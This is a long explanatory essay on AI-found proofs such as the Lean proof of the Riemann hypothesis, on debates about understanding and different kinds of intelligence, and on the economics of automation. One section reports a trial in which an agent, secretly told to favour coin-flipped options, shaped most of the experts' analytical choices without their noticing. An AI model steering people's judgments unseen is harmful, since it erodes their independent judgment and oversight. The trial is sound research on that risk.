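The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had already vetted the formal statement, that the code compiled, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check in which a program found no errors in all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. These checks come about as close as possible to a false-acceptance rate of zero.

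### What remains of breadth and depth

In March, Tao had said that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth. He also expected an AI to eventually solve a prestigious problem by finding a shortcut that everyone else had missed. He thought other people would then try the same tools on their own favourite problems and succeed 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

This was a well-supported description of the tools available in March, but as a forecast it held for only a few months. Tao was slow to change his mind about the hardest problems. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October, five weeks before Alpöge announced the proof, Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

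The results of 2026 refute the idea that AI can only solve neglected problems, since generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The October results also refute the idea that AI lacks depth because of the kind of system it is, as they came from a language model and most took one prompt. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) concluded that AI had overtaken people in arguably the most difficult of mental endeavours. That is fair if the endeavour is finding proofs of famous conjectures, but the Riemann proof is a weaker example of AI working alone than the October results.

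Tao was right that success on one problem is weak evidence of success on the next. OpenAI's model produced no result for about 91 per cent of its 4,000 problems, and even the strongest publicly available system solved 3 per cent of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. A mathematician who needs a particular theorem still cannot rely on AI to prove it. Human guidance also seems to have mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, reputedly the hardest of these problems, though one case can't show that it was necessary.

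Some people still attribute the Riemann proof to the volume of work AI can do. The neuroscientist Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than any person could. He writes that a proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and that AI can search across every field of mathematics at once.

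The tree is larger than the comparison suggests. If each step of a 100-step argument offered ten options, there would be 10^100 possible paths, far more than any feasible number of copies could try. A system that finds a long proof has to be good at choosing which steps to try, although running more copies can make up for some poor choices.

Zador's data instead suggest that the proof draws on an unusually wide range of mathematics. With Claude's help, he divided mathematics into 35 fields and assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to them. Two of the proofs were found with AI and three by people. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps connected different fields. This wide knowledge helped to solve one deep problem, so it differs from breadth in Tao's sense.

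The measurement is rough. Zador points out that he is not a mathematician and that software sorted the steps, partly by file name. The Riemann code also had to include a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked, which may have increased the number of fields. Still, if the pattern is real, AI's wide knowledge was one source of its depth, and the division of labour that Tao proposed in March has a weaker basis than it seemed.

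### Five stages of solving a problem

Neither breadth nor depth guarantees that anyone understands the result. Patel asked Tao in March whether an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and leave people surprised at how little they had learned from it. By August, Tao had divided problem solving into five stages, of which finding a proof is only the first:

1. **Generation** produces a proof. If mathematicians aimed only for this, they would get many wrong proofs, such as the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that arrived by email long before AI.
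2. **Verification** establishes that the proof is correct. It can still be unreadable.
3. **Exposition** explains the proof clearly to other mathematicians.
4. **Acceptance** happens when other mathematicians absorb the result and use it in their own work.
5. **Canonicalization** puts the result into textbooks, in its most natural form and with its best proof instead of its first one.

AI has sped up the first two stages most, and its record on the third is mixed. Tao finds that AI-written proofs tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry through the new ideas, and he thinks that polishing them could make this worse. When people write up a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the author struggled and where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled a paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by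 struggling through papers like it.

Tao considers the last two stages even harder to automate. Authors can encourage other mathematicians to accept a result, but cannot accept it on their behalf. Canonicalization is the slowest stage because it needs broad agreement, and Tao considers it the most valuable. It also produced much of the material from which AI learned mathematics.

If the first stages speed up and the others don't, unfinished work piles up between them. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. STOC's new rules are one response. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and that the share that used it is probably higher.

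On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, a simpler description of fluid flow, came first because it was written for human readers. The new Navier–Stokes proof came second, since people could follow its strategy but it still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last, because it existed only in Lean.

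In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao had suggested not publishing a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He wrote that a proof no human can explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The number theorist Brian Conrad went further and called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argued that Alpöge wasn't claiming intellectual credit in the traditional sense, and that everyone could now try to read what Alpöge had found.

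Persiflage has the better argument about releasing the proof, since a proof is easier to explain when many people can work on it. Tao's rule makes more sense for journals, where publication also gives the authors credit and takes up referees' time.

### An answer or a solution

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede defend a stricter version of Tao's view. They hold that a genuine solution has to be both a logical proof and an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, share and use elsewhere.

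De Toffoli and Duede argue that the distinction hardly mattered for most of history, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding the main ideas that made the theorem true. AI can, so a logical proof can now exist without the other kind. On this view, OpenAI provided an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not yet clearly a solution. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute's reason for wanting a proof: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

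They don't think understanding is enough either. The mathematician William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs, and two other mathematicians warned that such work could hold up progress in the field.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede extend the argument to the Riemann hypothesis. They write that an ordinary proof is special because readers can in principle check it themselves instead of trusting someone else. Checking Alpöge's original code this way is hardly practical, because just reading it, at one line a second for 40 hours a week, would take more than two years.

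A readable paper released alongside a Lean proof does not necessarily solve this. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. The written proof can contain a mistake even if the Lean proof is correct, because the computer never checked the written proof.

"Empty triumph" is too strong, because an answer can be valuable without an explanation. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation, and the assumption is now a theorem. Anyone who uses those results benefits, even if nobody understands Alpöge's proof.

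A reader of Persiflage's blog raised another objection, that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, although nobody understands its entire proof. But people wrote that proof in pieces, and they understood the pieces they wrote. Much of the Riemann proof had no human author who understood it. Still, mathematicians have long accepted proofs too big for one person to understand, so the amount of understanding they require is partly a matter of degree.

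De Toffoli and Duede argue persuasively that understanding is one of the main goals of mathematics. Their argument is about what people want from a proof and doesn't show any limit on what AI can do. It would support a lasting role for human mathematicians only if AI could not also help explain proofs.

### Shortening and explaining the Riemann proof

*Math after AI* argues that people will be able to keep up with AI's findings. Humans have always handled complexity by inventing better abstractions, which is how thousands of years of science now fit into an undergraduate course. AI can use abstraction to compress its findings too. People may not follow every step of a proof, just as nobody now checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

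Volunteers first tried to shorten the Riemann proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this removed at most about 8 per cent of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Volunteers also found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Mathlib.

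On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter version of the proof, written with Claude. They had restructured and rewritten the original rather than trimming it. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. An ordinary computer can compile it in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. Rubinstein found that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and that six different checkers accept it. A second edition, with about 300,000 lines, has a clearer structure and notes for human readers.

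Jay estimated that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. He assumed the same number of pages per line of code as in the original, which would have filled about 250,000 pages. Compact code probably contains more mathematics per line, so the true figure could be higher. Even if it were a few thousand pages, specialists could read it over time, which nobody was going to do with the original.

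People are also trying to explain the ideas. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini that describes the argument in the language of classical number theory. So far, the guide shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne's talk on the proof.

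None of this amounts to understanding yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". He said this before Sernau's version came out, but shorter code does not by itself explain why the theorem is true. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, because they "move only at biological speeds".

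AI already helps them, though. Claude helped to shorten the code, and three AI systems helped to write Rubinstein's guide, so AI is already doing part of Tao's third stage. It may be much worse at the last two stages. Even if it isn't, mathematicians would still be needed as readers, because an explanation succeeds only when its readers understand it. That is a much smaller role than the one Tao gave them in March, when he expected human experts to solve the hardest problems.

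## What it would mean for AI to be a different kind of intelligence

AI systems have found proofs that nobody yet understands, which can make them seem like a different kind of intelligence. People who describe AI this way can mean at least four things. They may mean that its strengths and weaknesses form an unfamiliar pattern, that it learns differently, that it lacks an expert's unwritten knowledge or understanding, or that it cannot be held accountable for a decision as a person can. All four claims are partly true, but evidence for one rarely supports the others.

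### Strange and jagged intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that intelligence is not a single line, although people often picture one with chess programs near the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. To place two minds on such a line, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one counts and add up the scores. A different, equally reasonable list could reverse the order.

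Suppose an AI scores 95 for mathematics and 20 for running a household, while a person scores 40 and 90. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent of the overall score and running a household for 30 per cent, the AI scores 72.5 and the person 55. If those weights are swapped, the AI scores 42.5 and the person 75.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Intelligence is more general if it covers more kinds of goals and environments, but no mind covers them all. People, for example, cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it. AI is a strange intelligence because it combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make.

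Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally labels pictures well gets it badly wrong. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither a bizarre mistake nor an excellent result on one test shows whether a system has general ability.

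The same pattern worries the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell more. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she describes systems that do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because their size doesn't affect the total. In 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

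A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler.

Jaggedness makes AI more work to check. A person who can solve the hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones, so an employer can learn a lot from a few samples of that person's work. An employer has to test a jagged system on each kind of task separately.

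AI's particular weaknesses often disappear, though. In March 2026, Tao thought that AI tools could solve only the easier problems. By October they had solved some of the hardest, though he still called AI's abilities extremely jagged. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds and AI have different architectures. That seems likely, but an advantage protects a job only if the job depends on it. AI's abilities could also remain very uneven and still exceed an expert's at every task an employer cares about.

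### Learning and forgetting

In his conversation with Patel, Tao also contrasted models with human collaborators. When he and another mathematician work on a problem, neither knows the answer at first. They try an idea, see why it fails and change it, and both gradually learn what works. Models could imitate this a little, Tao said, but "you run a new session and it's forgotten what it just did." At best, the session might become a tiny part of the next model's training data.

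Training sets a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A conversation normally adds to the text the model is reading but doesn't change its parameters. So while a student who spends a month on a failed proof may become a slightly better mathematician, a model that does the same is no better afterward.

Mitchell traces the difference to how learning begins. People have bodies, explore the world out of curiosity and care about the consequences of their actions, whereas a language model starts by predicting the next word in a text. She quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Today's models are a poor test of that prediction, because developers also train them on the results of the models' own attempts at mathematics and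 programming. A model learns far less about the world from having its answers checked than a child learns by exploring, but this training does go beyond imitating text.

Developers can partly make up for forgetting by giving agents written records. *CauProphet* (2026) describes an agent that analysed data on high-school students who had practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with AI scored 13.7 or 36.1 points higher out of 100 in practice, depending on the kind of AI, but the question was how they would do in a later exam without it. The agent found nothing directly applicable in its saved lessons. After the analysis, it added a lesson to judge learning by how students perform without AI.

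Records like this have an advantage over human memory because every copy of an agent can use them at once. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff with experiments comparing versions of a product. A procedure that one team writes for the agent becomes available to teams that had never exchanged methods before.

A proof assistant can also serve as memory. Once Lean has accepted a step, a later session can build on it, which gives the model the handhold that Tao found missing. The original Riemann proof was almost certainly too long for Claude to read in one session, so much of it probably rests on results saved from earlier sessions. People rely on written records too. Tao told Patel that he started his blog partly because he would learn a clever trick and find six months later that he could not reconstruct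 it.

Notes don't fully replace learning, because an agent has to find the right one and a note can contain only what somebody managed to put into words. Researchers are still working on continual learning, which would build new skills into a model's parameters. For now, Tao's description fits the models better than it fits the systems developers build around them.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

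Experts may never write down some of what they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people can pick out a familiar face among a million without being able to explain how. He called this tacit knowing and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) trace the debate that followed. Two of them work for a company that sells the memory hardware they recommend, but their history of the debate does not depend on it.

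In 1972, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea to argue that AI would fail. He wrote that skilled performance depends on embodied know-how that rules cannot capture. This was a strong objection to the AI of his time, because programmers had to write the rules it followed, and they could not write rules that experts were unable to state. Neural networks avoid this problem by learning from examples. Software now routinely recognises faces, even though nobody can interpret the numbers it uses.

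*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) reverses Dreyfus's argument. It claims that tacit knowledge cannot be written down as rules, and that the most valuable abilities of language models consist of such knowledge. If so, people and models both have tacit knowledge.

Models can also help experts express what they know. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models extracted unwritten know-how from experts' conversations. The extracted know-how improved answers to later questions more than the experts' own account of it did, and it helped novices learn.

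The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could explain but haven't. Somatic knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is in the body, and a machine could reproduce it. Collective knowledge comes from living in a society, and Collins did not expect machines to acquire it in the foreseeable future.

Collective knowledge is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Tao told Patel that nobody can grade a scientific idea in isolation, because its value depends partly on what other people later do with it. Base ten, for example, is useful largely because everyone uses it. Models can learn a lot about a society from what its members write, but they have much less influence on what it adopts.

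Critics can also accept that AI has every skill and still deny that it understands anything. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. By following the instructions, the person produces replies that seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than the person does.

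Philosophers still dispute Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program is not enough for understanding, but the dispute hardly affects whether AI can replace people. The room's replies are as good as a fluent speaker's, so a customer who needed only the replies could get them there even if Searle is right.

Understanding matters more when it is part of what people want, as when they want a proof they can follow. Chuma and colleagues report another observation by Tao, that people now announce AI results they can't answer questions or give talks about, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. This shows that somebody needs to understand the result, but it need not be the person who finds it.

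### Answering for a decision

Responsibility does not depend on how capable AI is. A doctor who makes a careless decision can lose their licence, and a client can sue an engineer. An AI system has no licence or money to lose, so responsibility falls on whoever built it, sold it or used it.

This gives people a reason to keep some decisions for themselves. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) gives the example of social surveys, where an AI agent can interview people and help analyse their answers, while researchers decide what the survey is for, whether it is valid and how to interpret the results. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule for research into causes: "agents assist; algorithms discover; scientists judge". It allows that agents may take a larger role if they can one day offer formal guarantees.

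Getting better at its work does not give AI the standing to be held responsible, but laws and customs can change. Companies already sign contracts and pay damages, although they are not people. Intuitions about blame may be shifting too, though blaming a program does not compensate anyone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants blamed the human more than the AI when the AI had little agency, meaning little freedom to act by itself, but blamed the AI more when it had a moderate amount.

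Requiring a person to take responsibility for the work also protects fewer jobs than it may seem to. Instead of a hundred analysts each writing and signing a report, one analyst could in principle sign a hundred reports written by AI agents. The number of people still needed depends on how carefully a signatory has to read. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that a record showing only "accept" or "reject" is no evidence that anyone checked.

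### A Copernican view of minds

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, ask what place would remain for human thought if AI matched or exceeded experts in every practical respect. They reject two opposite answers.

One view holds that human intellect has a permanent special status, so AI will always lack true understanding however well it performs. Klowden and Tao point out that people are also unreliable, uneven in their abilities and sometimes right by luck, but critics judge AI more harshly for the same failings. They compare this view to a "god of the gaps", a god credited only with what science has not yet explained. Playing chess well and conversing like a person both counted as signs of intelligence until machines could do them.

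The opposite answer is that AI will soon supersede all human thinking, so human contributions no longer matter. Klowden and Tao warn that people who accepted this might let their abilities decline until they could no longer monitor or understand the systems running their civilisation. They also say mathematicians shouldn't retreat into manipulating symbols without asking what the work is for.

Klowden and Tao model their alternative on Copernicus. Astronomers learned that the Earth is one planet among many, not the centre of the universe, but people still cared about the Earth. Klowden and Tao suggest that human and artificial intelligence likewise belong to one category and have different strengths. People can accept this and still care most about human thought.

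The view has held up, although the paper also describes deep conjectures as beyond a fully autonomous AI, a claim that OpenAI's October results disproved. But the view concerns the value of human thought, and doesn't establish that anyone will need human thought to get a job done. Putting people and AI in one category even makes replacement easier to imagine, because it gives people no special status that would stand in the way. Klowden and Tao expect people and AI to complement each other, but the comparison with planets cannot show how long that will last.

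### From "different" to "irreplaceable"

A different process can give the same result, so the fact that AI works differently from people does not show that it cannot replace them. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, and aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) includes the abstract of a study in which Serafin Grundl asked AI systems and economists to estimate the same causal effects. Their median estimates were generally similar, though the economists' estimates included more extreme values. AI reviewers ranked all three AI systems above the economists, but AI reviewers may favour work like their own.

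To make the argument valid, its supporters have to add that the job needs whatever AI lacks, that nothing else will do instead, and that AI will continue to lack it. What this requires depends on the difference they have in mind:

| How AI differs | What else has to be true for people to be irreplaceable |
|---|---|
| Uneven abilities | The job depends on a task at which AI stays weak, and nobody can reorganise the work to avoid it |
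| A different way of learning | The job needs skill that grows with practice, and neither written records nor newer models can supply it |
| No tacit knowledge or understanding | AI cannot learn the skill from examples, or customers want a person's understanding as well as the answer |
| No responsibility | Law or custom continues to require a person, and one person cannot answer for many times more work |

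These premises could be true of some jobs and false of others. None follows from the fact that AI is different.

The best chess engines find better moves than people do, and they use a very different process. Engines examine enormous numbers of positions and often choose moves that look strange to people. According to Klowden and Tao, no grandmaster has been able to beat the best engines for decades.

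For a while, a person and a chess engine together played better than either alone. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players used computers. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were good at running the engines and choosing which positions to examine further. People often cite this result as evidence that human–machine teams will always have the advantage.

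A person who improves an engine's play may make it worse once the engine gets better. Suppose the engine chooses a bad move in 10 per cent of positions, and its human partner corrects 30 per cent of the bad moves but replaces 2 per cent of the good ones with bad ones. The partner fixes the move in 3 per cent of positions and spoils it in 1.8 per cent, so the team plays better than the engine alone. If the engine improves until only 1 per cent of its moves are bad, the same partner, with the same error rates, fixes the move in 0.3 per cent of positions and spoils it in almost 2 per cent, so the team plays worse than the engine alone.

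Something like this happened in chess, where the people using engines found less to correct as the engines improved. In correspondence chess, whose main international federation allows engines, most top-level games now end in draws, and it is hard to show that the human players add much.

Chess players still have an occupation. Klowden and Tao note that chess is thriving and that players train with engines, use them to test old theories, and invent contests with varying amounts of AI help. Spectators want to watch people compete, which an engine cannot provide however well it plays, whereas a company that hires an analyst usually just wants the analysis.

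### Who makes the judgement calls?

The goal in chess is fixed, but in their work experts often must decide what to measure or which of two reasonable methods to use. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the work and the expert still makes these decisions.

An AI agent's prior beliefs can determine the result of its analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs analysed the same data in four fields and often reached opposing conclusions. Human researchers also disagree when they analyse the same data.

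Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of separating causes from coincidences. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the participants spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the service.

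The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options. One, described by Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never falsify data, and concede if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

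On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched its coin flips about half the time. Suppose the agent settles a share d of the decisions and people settle the rest independently:

share that match the agent = d + (1 − d)/2

A match of 86 per cent gives d = 72 per cent. On this simple model, the coin flips determined nearly three quarters of the decisions, and the experts' own views the rest.

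Having an opinion beforehand gave participants limited protection against the agent's influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But its leans on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through the choices that led to it.

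Afterwards, the participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The agent supplied much of the narrative in this trial, although Tao had told Patel in March that building a persuasive narrative might always be the human side of science.

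Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. Someone without a strong view can reasonably accept a good argument, and a persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect. The agent may also have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without it had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. However, the comparison group seems to have been about 11 people who did not use the agent and were not randomly chosen. The trial was also small, Anthropic makes the agent it tested, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

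So the trial doesn't show that experts accept wrong answers. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they do, from 20 professionals who did the same data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often worked more slowly so they could break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. Expertise may therefore help more with finding errors than with resisting a reasonable argument.

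Even harmless deference becomes a problem when many experts use the same model. Suppose they would otherwise split evenly and independently on a question, but each chooses the answer the model favours 86 per cent of the time. The correlation between any two experts' choices is then 0.72², or about 0.52. By the formula for effective votes, the whole group is worth fewer than two independent opinions, however large it is. A hundred analysts might appear to have reached the same conclusion separately when most of their agreement came from the model.

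According to 凤凰网, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could either present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Presenting both cases looks more promising, because many participants who already had a view gave it up anyway.

Better AI may make people less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which Dell'Acqua wrote before today's agents existed, models how people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, so a person with a better system can do worse than a person with a weaker one. In his experiment with 181 recruiters, those who received better AI recommendations judged job applicants less accurately. Skills can decline too. Chuma and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After AI assistance had become routine, they found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it.

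An organisation that relies on experts to check AI therefore needs to check the experts too. It could plant known errors in an agent's work and measure how many the experts catch. It could also randomise which answer the agent favours on open questions and measure how often the experts adopt that answer.

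## When a weaker or different worker can replace a person

An employer choosing between a person and an AI system compares what each costs and what each adds to the finished work. The employer may choose a weaker system because it is cheap, or reject a stronger one because its strengths are in tasks that don't limit output.

### Barely good enough

In 2019, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Automation and New Tasks* that brilliant machines threaten employment and wages less than "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to take over a task but raise productivity only slightly.

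The slides *Automation and Work* (2019) describe two opposite effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect always reduces demand, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect raises it, because cheaper production lets firms sell more and leaves customers with money to spend on other things that people make.

Suppose a company pays its staff $10 for each customer query they resolve, and an AI system can resolve one for $9.50. If the company switches, the staff lose $10 of paid work per query, while the company and its customers gain 50 cents between them. If the system cost 50 cents per query, the staff would lose the same amount of work, but the gain would be $9.50, which would create far more demand for labour elsewhere.

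An AI system that needs many attempts and expensive checks can easily be a so-so technology, because those costs use up most of the saving. Some automation does even worse. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Acemoglu gave the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later called the attempt a mistake.

AI can displace people without being better than them. Workers as a group may be better off with excellent AI than with mediocre AI if they have other tasks to move to.

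### How easily AI labour stands in for human labour

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily employers swap one input for another. If AI labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human labour, they raise the ratio of AI to human labour by σ per cent. The standard way to build this into a model is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (½H^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

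Y is output, H is human labour and M is AI labour. The two halves give them equal weight, which keeps the example simple. Start with one unit of each, so that output is also 1, then let AI labour grow a hundredfold while human labour stays the same. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | People's share of income | Human wage |
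|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 50% → over 99.9% | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 38 times | 50% → 4% | 3.4 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 times | 50% → 1% | unchanged |

At an elasticity of 0.3, human labour limits output so much that even unlimited AI labour would raise it by only 35 per cent, and nearly all the income would go to people. At an elasticity of 3, AI labour produces most of the output and earns most of the income, leaving 4 per cent for people. The human wage still rises more than in the first case, because total output is so much larger.

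The wage doesn't fall in any row, but it can fall if the elasticity changes. Suppose AI labour has grown a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.3, and a new model then becomes a perfect substitute for people. Output rises from 1.35 to 50.5, but the human wage drops by 63 per cent, because people lose the premium they had been earning for work that only they could do.

### When every step has to succeed

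If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A job with one weak step can fail more often than that, even if the other steps are more reliable. With nine steps at 99 per cent and one at 50 per cent, the job succeeds 46 per cent of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect raises this only to 50 per cent, while improving the weak one to 99 per cent raises it to 90 per cent.

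The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among a job's tasks. When machines take over some of the tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

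Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model step by step. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Multiplying the qualities of all the tasks together gives the job's output. Machines then take over k of the tasks and do each with quality θ:

output before = (ah/n)^n

output after = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

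If a worker has ten tasks, ten hours and a = 1, she does each task with quality 1 and output is 1. If machines take over five of the tasks with quality θ, she can spend two hours on each of the other five and do them with quality 2. Output is then θ^5 × 2^5, which is more than 1 if θ is above 0.5. A machine just over half as good as the worker can therefore raise output, even with no advantage in volume.

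The model's assumption that doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality favors such machines. A lawyer who spends ten times as long preparing for one negotiation is unlikely to do it ten times as well. If extra time helps less than the model assumes, the machine has to be closer to the worker's standard to replace them.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers can earn more when AI takes over part of their job, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. They also argue that indices of a job's "exposure" to AI overstate displacement when they only add up the tasks AI could do.

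### The last ten per cent of a job

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents could spend that time on strategy and on understanding their clients. Alternatively, there could be less legal work for people and fewer lawyers.

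Demand partly determines which of these happens. Imas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers buy the same number of calculators, the firm needs only one worker. If lower prices lead customers to buy more than ten times as many, the firm hires more workers.

Whether a firm replaces a worker also depends on how many tasks the job has. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. The firm still has to employ someone if the worker has 19 other tasks that only people can do, but it saves the whole wage if this was the last task that needed a person. Imas is therefore more worried about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do many different things.

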